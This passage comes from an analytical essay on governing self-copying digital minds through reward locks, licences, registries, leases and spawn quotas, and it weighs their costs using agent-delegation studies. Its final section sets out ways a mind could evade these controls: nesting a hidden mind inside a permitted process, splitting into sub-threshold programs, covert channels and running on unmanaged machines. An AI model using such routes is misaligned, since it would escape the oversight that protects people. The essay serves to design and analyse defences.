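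AESP's guarantees also depend on where the software runs. The policies, budgets and signing keys must be stored where the agent can't write to them, and the agent must have no other way to get a signature. Wang says the policy guarantee is void if an agent can call the signing functions directly. All the guarantees fail if an attacker controls the owner's phone. The protocol also isn't designed to stop an agent from talking its owner into a bad decision. A waterworks mind might find it easier to persuade an official than to forge a signature, and an official with many requests to review may stop reading them closely. Wang has published the software and a plan for testing how well it blocks unauthorised payments, but the paper presents the results as untested hypotheses.

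### Identifiers for today's agents

AESP works for one owner's agents, while other proposals would identify agents to everyone they deal with. Under the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, each running instance of an AI system would have its own identifier, linked to information such as safety certificates, past incidents, and the instances that created it or that it created. In one example, a user's agent creates many subagents to make scam phone calls, and investigators use these links to trace the subagents to the original agent and its user.

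Chan and colleagues point out that users could break these links, for example by copying the contents of one session into a new one by hand. The company running the system might not notice that the second instance came from the first. A mind could do the same by writing out its memories and plans and giving them to an apparently unrelated program. To catch this, a company could look for similarities between the inputs of different instances, but Chan and colleagues consider such intrusive methods appropriate only where the stakes are high.

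Their proposal is also much weaker than a licence. It recommends limited experiments and says that systems without identifiers should still be able to use online services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds certificates that an issuer can revoke and ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person. Neither scheme stops an unregistered agent from running, so a registry of minds would depend on hosts to refuse unregistered minds and could not control those running elsewhere.

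Researchers still disagree about who should issue the identifiers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one organisation's systems, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that agents or their owners can generate cryptographically without a central provider. That would suit a marketplace of agents, but a mind that could generate its own valid identifier wouldn't need anyone's permission to exist. It could also leave its record behind by generating a new identifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a record of an agent's past conduct is useful only if the agent can't return under a new identity.

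By late October 2026, the United States had principles for agent identity but no general registry. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the standards agency NIST published a concept paper in February. It included questions about whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how organisations should issue and revoke credentials. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

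NIST followed in October with ten principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. A registry of minds would need something close to these principles, but they cover what an agent may access, not what it is rewarded for. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

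### Revocation and short leases

After a lock fails, an unlocked mind keeps running until somebody notices, the authority acts, and the host learns of the revocation. Noticing will probably take longest. If inspectors visit on a fixed day each week, a mind could restore an approved planner the night before. Random visits are harder to prepare for. With a one-in-seven chance of a visit each day, and a 95% chance that a visit reveals the fault, detection takes a little over seven days on average. If the host learned of a revocation in an hour instead of a day, the total time would therefore fall by only about an eighth.

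Inspections would also expose a mind's private thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its code could be public so that everyone could verify it. But this inspector would need its own lock and licence, and the authority would need another way to check it.

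If a host loses contact with the registry, it may never receive notice that a licence has been revoked. Under a short lease, the licence expires unless the authority keeps renewing it. With a one-day lease, a mind on a disconnected host stops within a day, so the waterworks mind gains nothing by blocking the revocation notice. Holtman's design, in which an agent treats the absence of signed messages as a button press, works on the same principle. However, a failure at the registry could stop every mind at once, including those running the pumps. A longer lease for essential work would reduce that risk, but it would also give an unlocked mind more time before it stops.

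Leases create another problem if each renewal requires the full test. A test that wrongly refuses 2% of sound minds seems tolerable if each mind takes it once. But if a sound mind has to pass every month, and the errors are independent, its chance of lasting a year is 0.98¹², or about 78%. With weekly tests, the chance is 35%. It would be better to separate renewal from testing. Frequent automatic renewals would check only that the authority hadn't revoked the licence, and full inspections would take place less often. A mind that failed an inspection could be paused and tested again by a different method.

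New minds could face stricter terms than established ones. Claudia Pap Mangel suggested giving human parents a provisional licence that would oblige them to obtain a full one within a set time, according to Philosophy Break. The reservoir mind could similarly begin with a short lease, a small quota and no right to create other minds, which would prevent it from multiplying before its first inspection.

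Revocation can't undo what a mind has already done. An AESP owner can freeze an agent at any time, but the freeze doesn't recall payments the agent has already sent. If the reservoir mind turns out to be unlocked, the authority also has to deal with the minds that the reservoir mind has made. The authority can use the lineage in the registry to find them, but those minds may be sound, so it has better reason to inspect them than to shut them all down.

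### The claims of a mind refused permission

A digital mind might matter morally for its own sake, in which case refusing it a license could wrong it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest judging such restrictions by asking whether people would accept them in similar circumstances. They write that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or obtain a permit under a quota. If people would accept such rules for themselves, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves at will. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that freedom of reproduction needs to be adapted for minds with superhuman abilities to reproduce.

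This supports a limit on numbers more clearly than it supports a compulsory lock. A lock fixes part of what the child will want, which a permit to have a child does not do. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that giving children particular dispositions by genetic engineering would be more controversial than bringing them up with certain values. But humans are born with reward systems that they can't freely rewrite, so a lock gives a digital child something that every human child already has. The authority's choice of which reward to lock in may be harder to justify than the lock itself.

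In *Licensing Parents*, LaFollette (1980) makes the best-known case for requiring people to get permission before raising a child. He argues that society should require a licence for an activity if it can harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and there is a reasonably reliable test of that competence. Driving and medicine meet these conditions, and he thinks parenting does too. He answers the objection that people have a right to raise children by arguing that the right depends on not abusing or neglecting them. He wants to exclude only very bad parents and points out that adoption agencies already screen applicants more strictly than he proposes.

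LaFollette's argument applies only partly to new minds, because he wants to protect the child, and an unlocked mind might be perfectly happy. The risk falls on people who depend on its work and anyone who needs the computation it uses. The case for refusing a licence is therefore strong for a mind that would run reservoirs, but much weaker for one that would enjoy itself harmlessly within its maker's quota. LaFollette says he would accept something less drastic than a ban if it protected children equally well, such as tax incentives for licensed parents and closer supervision of the rest. A comparable scheme could let small unlocked minds run in isolation, without permission to affect anything outside or create other minds. That would protect the city, but it would also give the waterworks mind a legal way to produce the reward that the lock was meant to put out of reach.

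One practical objection to LaFollette is that nobody can reliably predict who will mistreat a child. He answers that tests for doctors and drivers are imperfect too, and cites a questionnaire from a Nashville hospital that placed 20% of those interviewed in a high-risk group. Serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the rest. But those figures imply that the questionnaire missed almost half of the breakdowns, and most of the people it flagged may have been adequate parents. A test of minds might be more accurate because inspectors can read and rerun a program, or less accurate because the applicant can design the program to pass.

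LaFollette would let people who are refused reapply easily, so that competent parents could correct a mistake. In the example with 10,000 applicants, a second attempt with independent errors would approve about 194 of the 198 sound minds that were wrongly refused. It would also approve nearly five more unlocked minds, almost doubling the number that get through. And a mind could revise its design and reapply a thousand times in an afternoon. A fair compromise might be to allow one or two appeals to a different inspector and to give reasons for the refusal specific enough for an honest mind to fix the fault. But more specific reasons would also make it easier for a dishonest mind to hide the fault.

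Other critics worry about the power that licensing gives the state. *Should Parents Be Licensed?*, a hostile commentary on the debate, argues that the real issue is whether the state should have totalitarian power over its citizens' reproductive decisions. An authority that licensed minds would have even more control, because it would approve their motives as well as their number. If digital minds could vote, the authority could shape the electorate. But if creation were unregulated, anyone with enough computers could do the same by mass-producing supporters. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies will have to regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

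How much a refusal harms the maker depends partly on how its designers built it. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman for adapting human rights to beings whose desires will be chosen by people. Its example is an AI system trained only to spread political messages, which might experience being silenced as we would experience being unable to breathe. A mind built to want copies of itself could suffer as badly if refused them, while a mind built without that desire might not care. Designers could avoid much of the conflict by not creating strong desires that they intend to frustrate.

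A mind that is already running has a stronger claim than one that doesn't exist yet. If the authority refuses the first licence, the reservoir mind never starts and only its maker can object, but refusing to renew stops a mind that may have plans and attachments. Pausing the mind and keeping its saved state would let the authority correct an error. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that AI systems may be owed compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and that preserving the systems would allow them to be compensated later.

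### When the lock itself is mistaken

In a long drought, the city might need people to use less water, but the waterworks mind would still have a reason to pump as much as it could. The lock prevents the mind from correcting this mistake. The licensing rules then spread it, because every new mind that runs a waterworks must have the approved component.

The waterworks mind may be the first to notice the fault, and it could apply for permission to build a successor without the lock. But a mind that wanted easy reward would make the same application and might give the same reasons. The waterworks mind should therefore be able to report the fault and offer evidence, but not vote on the remedy. An earlier saved version of the mind wouldn't be an impartial judge either. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier versions could approve or veto later changes to a mind, but a version that still valued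 pumping more water might veto the change the city needed.

In most cases the city needs a successor with a better reward component, locked in the same way as the old one. The city's representatives could decide what the waterworks should aim for, engineers could write the new component, and the licensing authority could check it without having any power to choose the goal. No single official could then remove a lock, and a mind that wanted to get rid of its own would have to deceive several groups. The designers could also test the proposed component on past records. If it would have raised the waterworks mind's scores from 0.6 to 0.95 without any change in how the mind ran the pumps, they would have a reason to investigate where the proposal came from.

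AESP treats some changes more strictly than others. An owner who wants to raise an agent's budget has to confirm it with a fingerprint or face scan, while changes such as a later expiry date need only an ordinary confirmation. For reward locks, it would be safest to apply the strictest procedure to every change in the approved component, instead of making it harder to remove a lock than to add one, because replacing one locked goal with another isn't clearly a loosening or a tightening.

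An unlocked successor might be justified as an experiment if the designers didn't know what the right goal was and wanted to see how a mind would revise its own. The same groups would have to agree to it. The successor would need a small quota and a short lease, and it would not be allowed to control real pumps or create other minds. The waterworks mind should receive no reward from the experiment, so that it has less reason to ask for one.

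The people in charge may also refuse to admit that the lock is wrong. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that remove the will to reverse them. A lock deliberately removes that will from the mind that carries it, so people outside must keep the ability to reverse the choice. One safeguard would be to give each approved reward component its own expiry date. The city would then have to defend its choice of goal every few years, even if no mind or official had complained.

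## What the controls cost honest delegation

Quotas, supervised creation and licences also hold back minds that don't want to escape their locks. If the waterworks mind is honest, the city loses something each time the mind can't create a useful helper or has to wait for one. Nobody can measure that loss yet for digital minds, but researchers have measured how teams of language-model agents compare with single agents, and how much work agents fail to finish when software checks their permissions.

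### Why an honest mind would create another

The waterworks mind might want forty agents to search forty districts for leaks at the same time, or a specialist in water chemistry, a subject it rarely needs. It might also want a second opinion on a drought plan from an agent that didn't help write it, or a temporary helper to sort one day's maintenance reports.

Each control hinders a different kind of delegation. A cap on the number of new minds limits parallel search, and requiring a licence for every new design delays the creation of specialists. If every child has to copy an approved design, a second opinion may have the same blind spots as the first. Any delay makes short-lived helpers less useful, because a one-minute job is hardly worth delegating if permission takes two minutes.

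Limiting a delegate's access to what its subtask needs hinders honest minds fairly little. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes this limit as part of a framework in which one agent transfers authority and responsibility to another along with the work. The waterworks mind can read every meter and set every valve, but its leak searcher would get read-only access to the meters in one district, and anything the searcher created would get the same access or less. An attacker who took over the searcher would gain very little.

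Narrow permissions become a nuisance when a job turns out differently than expected. The searcher may discover that it also needs the pump records and have to ask for them. Tomašev and colleagues also want separate rules about which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent can be good at operating a valve but bad at judging who else should operate it. Such an agent would need an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

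Under the proposal, the checks would depend on the task. Agents would have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when it needed it and only for the length of the task, sometimes with a person's approval. Some jobs are too small to delegate this way, because the negotiation and checking would take more effort than the job is worth. If a host also reviewed every request to create a new mind, jobs would have to be larger to be worth delegating, so an honest mind would do more small jobs itself.

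### When several agents beat one

A limit on spawning matters only if the extra agents would have helped. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

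| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all the teams and tasks was −0.3%, so a ban on subagents would have made almost no difference on average. But it would have reduced the best success rate in financial analysis from 63% to 35%.

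The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

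Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The statistical relationship behind the rule weakens when the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same task set. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and better ones now exist. If the rule holds, better models will need less help from other agents with these tasks, though people will also give them harder tasks.

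There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The team produces M from C, so M can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

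Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that uses all of C perfectly can therefore do at least as well as an agent that sees only M. The experiments used questions that require combining several facts, and gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens to think with. At 500 tokens, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent got 39.0% right, a team working in sequence got 37.6%, and a pair of debaters got 38.0%. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but that was too few for either a single agent or a team to reason usefully.

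The inequality assumes that the single agent already has all the information. In the financial tasks the agents had to find it, and several agents could search more places than one, which may be why the teams did better. Tran and Kiela also note that real models use long or cluttered material poorly, which can let a team catch up with a single agent. The waterworks mind might want help with ten years of meter readings for the same reason.

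Work that runs through a conversation seems to gain less from delegation. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. The multi-agent team had a coordinator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. In 13 valid comparisons with a single agent, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. With no token limit, it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

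Part of this may be due to the particular team of agents tested. The coordinator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. When ordered to change records, the database agent failed to follow the order exactly about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it.

A spawn cap would therefore hurt the waterworks mind's search for leaks more than its drought plan, in which each week's release of water depends on the week before. It would hardly affect a conversation with one angry resident. Even in the leak search, forty helpers sharing the quota of 20 units of computation a second don't compute any faster than one helper with all 20. They save time if each spends most of its time waiting, perhaps for the pressure in a pipe to settle, but one well-designed helper could start all forty tests and wait for them together.

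The cap could also be fairly low. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team takes grows faster than its size. A single agent needed about 7 turns, and a team with a coordinator about 28. They estimate that, on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for its own reasoning. One older model did best with seven agents, so the number depends on the model and how the team is arranged.

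The evidence on independent checking is mixed. Kim and colleagues report that teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, but the policy adviser in Yang and Shi's team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. Neither experiment measured the checking that matters most for a lock, where an inspector looks for something the maker may want to hide. An extra agent could be worth having for such inspections even if it never improved the pumping.

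### The cost of checking and the cost of refusing

A control can cost an honest mind time while the host decides, or it can cost the whole job if the host wrongly says no. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, measured both for current agents. The system checks each action outside the model, against six conditions:

- The agent has a verified identity.
- Its permissions, budget and earlier actions allow the new one.
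- The request belongs to the current session.
- A person has approved the action, if its possible impact is high.
- The system can record it.
- It fits the task that the user declared.

The condition about earlier actions is unusual. An agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send outside email, but not to do both in one session. Permissions and budgets also narrow each time one agent delegates to another.

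The evaluation had 3,154 instances, some of them drawn from the same pool of tasks.

| Part of the evaluation | Instances | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, a set of scripted attacks | 1,054 | Successful data theft fell from 100% to 0%, and other direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| ASB, another set of attacks | 400 | Successful attacks fell from 100% to 15% |
| AgentDojo, with a live agent doing its user's work | 949 | The agent finished fewer tasks |
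| AgentDojo, with an attack forced into the agent's actions | 609 | Successful data theft fell from 75–100% to 0% |
| Chains of delegation, two to eight steps long | 99 | All gave the expected result |
| Attacks designed to beat the system | 43 | The system blocked 23 of 24 forbidden attempts |

With the forced attacks, successful data destruction also fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Only one forbidden attempt got through. It split the theft across two sessions, and the system doesn't carry its memory of past actions between sessions.

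The controls kept the agent from finishing some honest work in both settings Muruaga tried. When the system denied every action that needed a person's approval, the share of tasks the agent finished fell by 13.9 percentage points, or about 132 of 949 tasks. When a simulated person was always available to approve such actions, it fell by 8.6 points, or about 82 tasks. Having an approver therefore recovered only about two-fifths of the loss. The other conditions, which no approval could override, caused the rest.

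The checks took almost no time. On an idle laptop, a typical decision took about 0.05 milliseconds, and 99% took 0.24 milliseconds or less. Narrowing the permissions for a new agent typically took 0.015 milliseconds. These figures exclude the model's own computing time and any network delay. Faster checks would hardly have helped the honest user, though more accurate rules might have. Looser rules would have been dangerous, because when Muruaga removed a single forbidden combination from the list used against InjecAgent, data theft went back up from 0% to 39.9%.

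These experiments counted refused actions, not refused spawns. A mind that can't have a helper may still do the job itself, only more slowly, so refusing spawns could lose a smaller share of work. A host can compare two grants in well under a millisecond, but a licence check would take much longer because it runs the new mind through thousands of simulated days. Refusals also add up for a mind that delegates a lot. At the licence test's 2% rate of false refusals, a job that needs 20 new helpers would get all of them only about two-thirds of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

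### A person for every new agent

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026), a gateway between AI agents and a company's reporting database, takes the strict approach to delegation. A person approves a task together with limits on how many distinct facts it may release. The agent and all its descendants share those limits, so an agent can't get more data by dividing its questions among its children. An agent can propose a child, but a person must approve the child's access, which rules out autonomous delegation for any work that needs the database.

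*FactGate* also burdens honest users in both of the ways that Muruaga measured. A query costs between 21.8 and 144 times as much as asking the database directly. The gateway can count released facts exactly only for certain kinds of query, so it accepted just 55% of 40 test queries written by a language model. A licensing authority that accepted only designs it could fully analyse would likewise reject some unusual but harmless minds.

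Human approval might be manageable for a few sensitive databases. For every new agent in a large organisation, it would take an enormous staff. Take 30,000 running agents, the figure Anthropic gave in September 2026 for its main internal platform. If each creates one child an hour, and a person spends two minutes on each request, the reviews take

30,000 × 2 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 reviewer-hours

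every hour. A thousand people would have to be reviewing at any given moment. To cover all 168 hours of the week with 40-hour jobs, the organisation would need 4,200 reviewers, without allowing for holidays or lunch.

Two minutes is also too short. A reviewer could see which files a child would use, but couldn't tell whether its planner follows the locked score. Half-hour reviews would take 15,000 reviewer-hours every hour. Reviewers would also get bored. If one child in 10,000 were unlocked, a reviewer who handled 240 requests a day would see one about every 42 working days and approve harmless ones in between. Tomašev and colleagues point out that designers need to know how many agents a person can oversee before fatigue causes too many mistakes.

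Eisenach and colleagues start from the same problem, that human attention is the one part of their system that doesn't grow with computing power. In L3M, an agent can act without asking anyone if the system can undo the action or has limited it in advance. A riskier action goes to a second model, which has no tools, and the agent and this model look for a safer way to do the same thing. A person decides only if they don't find one, and sees a description of the action's effect instead of a line of code.

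Machine reviewers would greatly reduce the cost of checking new minds. If each review still took two minutes, 1,000 reviewers could keep up with 30,000 agents. But the city would be trusting 1,000 copies of one reviewer, which would all make the same mistakes, whereas 4,200 people would at least make different ones. A mind that discovered what the machine reviewer overlooks could get any number of children past it.

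### Cheaper arrangements

An organisation could also review fewer children. The table compares some ways of doing this for the same 30,000 agents, assuming that 95% of new children fall below the size threshold or belong to an approved type, and that a person spends two minutes reviewing each of the remaining 5%.

| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours per hour | Unlocked minds it could let through |
|---|---|---|
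| Review of every child | 1,000 | Any that the reviewer fails to recognise |
| Free spawning below a size threshold | 50 | Any small enough |
| Pre-approved types of child | 50, plus the work of approving each type | Any made possible by a fault in a type |
| A pooled quota without review | 0 | Any that fit within the family's total |
| Review of 1% of children after they start | 10 | Nearly all, at least for a while |

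A size threshold suits short-lived helpers and resembles the minimum job size that Tomašev and colleagues describe, but they would exempt a job only if it was also unimportant and predictable. Writing to the engineer in charge of the lock is neither, even when a tiny helper does it. The exemption should therefore depend on what a helper can reach as well as its size. Even then, the host would give up on the lock for every mind below the threshold, and many of those could fit in the waterworks mind's spare 20 units.

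With pre-approved types, the authority examines each type of mind once, such as a leak searcher or a report sorter, and the host lets the waterworks mind start as many exact copies as its quota allows. The 1,000 reviewer-hours otherwise needed for a single hour's requests would allow 20 hours of review for each of 50 types. This weakens the lock less than the other shortcuts do, provided that the copies can't rewrite themselves into something else. It would probably also preserve much of the benefit of teamwork, because an analyst of company filings or a searcher of pipes does much the same job every time. But the mind would have to do without new types of specialist, or at least wait for them to be approved.

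The types might also be unsafe in combination, even if each is safe alone. A leak searcher that can read maintenance schedules and a clerk that can write to engineers could together produce a convincing request to open the lock. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends evaluating a group of agents as a whole, but warns that the number of possible situations multiplies with each agent and that the same starting point can lead to different results. Fifty types make 1,225 pairs, and testers would have to run each pair many times. Forbidding certain combinations in advance, as Muruaga's system does with actions, would be more practical, though somebody has to work out which ones to forbid.

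A pooled quota lets an honest mind divide its allowance however it likes without asking a person. *FactGate* pools its limits on data similarly. A fact that one agent has already obtained uses none of the limit when a relative asks for it again, so overlapping work doesn't reduce what honest agents can obtain. But a pool does the least of all these arrangements to enforce reward locks, because nobody checks whether any member of the family has a lock.

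A host should also avoid copying one of *FactGate*'s defaults, which gives each task in a family its own allowance of 128 requests, counting refused ones. A family of ten tasks can therefore collect 1,280 refusals, each of which reveals a little about the data. If a mind's children could each submit designs for a licence, the family would learn about the test in the same way, so the host should pool refused applications across the family too.

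Reviewing helpers after the fact removes the wait. But a helper that runs for ten minutes may be gone before anyone looks at it, so the host would have to keep a copy of its program. An unlocked mind would also already have had its reward by the time of the review.

The threat of a later review might still discourage a mind from trying. In the earlier example, a subagent that opened the lock was worth 4 to the waterworks mind, and the mind's own future was worth 6. Suppose that the host permanently pauses any mind it catches, that it always catches the ones it reviews before the lock opens, and that building the subagent costs nothing. If p is the chance of a review, the mind can expect to gain

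4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

This is positive until p reaches 0.4. To remove the temptation, the host would have to review 40% of all new children, which would take 400 reviewer-hours every hour. A 1% sample would be far too small for that, but it could still reveal locks that honest makers had left out by mistake and give the authority a rough estimate of how common those mistakes were.

### Who pays, and who wants looser limits

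The people who set these limits mostly won't bear the losses they cause. Everyone will know the authority made a mistake if it licenses an unlocked mind that later neglects the reservoirs, but if it refuses a sound leak searcher, probably nobody will connect the refusal to the water lost. The authority therefore has a reason to refuse too often. The manager of the waterworks has a reason to want too few refusals, because delays show up in every month's figures, while an unlocked mind may never appear.

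Publishing decision times separately from the number of sound minds the authority refuses would help show which problem needs fixing. If decisions take too long, the city can pay for more reviewers without changing the rules. If the authority is refusing sound minds, it needs a better test, because extra reviewers would apply the same rules. A single complaint that "the controls are too slow" could lead to a higher spawn cap, which neither problem calls for.

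Charging the maker a flat fee for each review could change what honest minds build. The waterworks mind would save money by creating one large, permanent assistant instead of forty small helpers that each ran for an hour. The assistant would be harder to inspect and would have more access and more time to go wrong. The mind might also do more of the work inside its own process, where there is nothing to review. A charge based on a child's size, permissions and running time would be better, because the small helpers would still be cheaper.

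Competition adds to the pressure to loosen the controls. A city that reviews every helper may take a week to find leaks that its neighbour finds in a day, and it can't easily show its residents the benefit. Developers of current agents already adjust such limits. Anthropic, for example, cut Claude Code's nesting limit and later raised it again. A higher limit is also hard to reverse, because honest minds will have organised their work around it and lowering it would interrupt useful jobs.

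The pressure to approve requests quickly would be greatest in an emergency. If a water main burst at three in the morning and the mind asked for forty helpers, the engineer on duty would probably approve all forty without reading the requests. The designers could prepare by reserving some computation for emergencies and letting the mind use it only for types of helper that the authority has already approved. The extra allowance should expire automatically after a few hours, because people might otherwise keep it for convenience.

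## Ways around the controls

The controls could fail even if nobody loosened them. The guarantee against unlocked minds assumes that every mind starts with a lock, creates only locked minds and never loses its own lock. A mind that wants easy reward needs to make only one of these assumptions false. Soares and colleagues objected that blocking the known routes leaves such a mind with the same reason to look for others. Five kinds of gap seem especially hard to close.

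### A mind inside a permitted process

The waterworks mind has permission to run its own planning program. If that program's computations include a second mind with its own reward component, the host still detects only one permitted process. This is nested execution, and it means the premise that locked minds create only locked minds no longer holds. Supervised creation, the licence check and the registry all miss the inner mind because the host never receives a request to start it.

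A process that runs a second mind inside itself is still bound by its quota, because the inner mind's operations count as the process's own. The same is true of any third mind running inside the second. Even if the host has no idea what the process is doing, it knows the maximum computation that any hidden minds could be using.

Permissions also apply to the nested mind. In L3M, a program that an agent writes runs with the permissions the agent already has. By analogy, a nested mind couldn't open a valve that its maker couldn't open. This protects the city but does little to enforce the lock, because a mind that existed only to enjoy a perfect score wouldn't need to read files or do any other input or output. L3M's hooks, which are small programs that decide how an agent responds to events such as incoming mail, already run without doing any of those things.

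Designers could narrow the gap by giving the process less compute. If standard programs on the host took over the water forecasts and pump models, which use 70 of the 100 units the waterworks mind needs, the mind's own process would need only 30. Another mind hidden in that process could then use at most 30 units. But the waterworks mind could no longer improve its forecasts and models, and improving them was one of the reasons for letting it edit itself.

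### Parts too small to check

A host might let small programs start without a licence so that delegating tasks stays easy. Suppose the threshold is 1 unit of computation a second and a reward-seeking mind needs 5. Ten programs that use half a unit each would all qualify, and together they could do everything the mind does. This also breaks the premise about creation, because each program passes supervision separately and the licensing authority never examines the whole mind.

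Limits that apply to one step at a time may share this weakness. A reader of *In theory* suggested that an agent could have an arbitrarily large impact through a long series of actions, each below the limit. Armstrong replied that it was a bit more complicated than that, so the question remains open for impact penalties. A threshold on program size does have the weakness, because many programs that are each below the threshold can together exceed it.

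The host could cap the total compute used by each family's unlicensed programs. With a cap of 3 units, no family could assemble a 5-unit mind from these programs, however finely it divided the work. The waterworks mind could still run thirty pump timers at 0.1 units each. But two families could put 3 units each into a joint mind. The cap would also be useless if a mind could run on 0.1 units, so whoever sets it has to know roughly how small a mind can be.

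Regulators could also treat programs that regularly exchange information as one program and check them together. But legitimate pump controllers exchange information too, because opening one valve changes the pressure at the next. Forty of them might look like one large program and need a licence, which would bring back much of the delay the threshold was supposed to avoid.

The parts might also run one after another, with each saving its results for the next. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) requires a confined program to be memoryless, so it can't keep information from one call to the next. Applying this rule to unlicensed programs would help a host prevent them from leaving files for one another. A leak searcher would then have to start each night without the previous night's pressure readings, unless the host supplied them.

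### Channels that nobody listed

Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, was writing about a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. It isn't enough to keep the program out of other people's files, because information can leave in three ways:

- Through storage, which includes less obvious things than the contents of files. If an outsider can tell whether a file is in use, the program can signal by opening and closing it.
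- Through legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services. The owner has to receive a bill, and the amount could encode part of the data. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce this to a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing it to zero is harder.
- Through covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all. A program that works harder at some moments than at others changes the speed of the whole computer, and another program can notice.

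Even a tiny effect on the computer's speed is enough for a suitable code to get the information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

Limiting a program's visible channels therefore limits only the ones that somebody has thought of. Lampson argued that a trustworthy system would have to list every channel and block each one, but he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. He claimed only that his examples covered every possibility he had been able to think of. A leak also tends to leave no trace, whereas a program that does its job badly gives the customer wrong answers as evidence. The city would notice if the waterworks mind neglected the pumps, but it might never notice that a design for an unlocked mind had leaked out.

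Lampson wrote about leaked data, so applying his work to minds is an analogy, but a close one, because a mind's program is also data. The controls would also add new channels for leaks. For example, a public record of how many units each mind used would work much like the bill in Lampson's paper.

The surest remedy is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that any untrusted program called by a confined one must also be confined. This resembles the rule that a locked mind may create only locked minds. The customer would also decide everything the program could put into its legitimate and covert channels, and the system would enforce those decisions, if necessary by slowing the program down or making it do unneeded disk reads.

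Such measures can reduce a system's performance. Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing covert ones seemed to require an unreasonable loss. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

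A similar limit would be useful for legitimate channels. Suppose the waterworks mind may send its engineers only orders from a standard list of 100, and at most 20 a day. Each order carries about 6.6 bits, so the mind can send about 133 bits a day. At that rate, sending a full copy of one gigabyte would take about 165,000 years, but sending a reward-seeking mind of 1,000 bytes would take only 60 days. The mind could send more by varying the times of its orders, unless the host released them on a fixed schedule. The limit would also prevent the mind from explaining an unusual fault to the engineers if the standard orders didn't cover it.

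METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI communicated with one another through a channel that nobody had planned. This supports Lampson's warning about incomplete lists. It doesn't show how a mind with a reward lock would behave, because those agents had no such lock and weren't trying to create minds without one.

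### Machines that the host doesn't control

None of the controls applies to a machine outside the scheme. The quota doesn't cover its computation, nobody supervises the creation of processes, and programs can start without a licence. Even an exact copy of a locked mind would probably be unlocked there. The waterworks mind can't edit its reward component because its host blocks the attempt, but an ordinary computer wouldn't stop a copy from editing its own.

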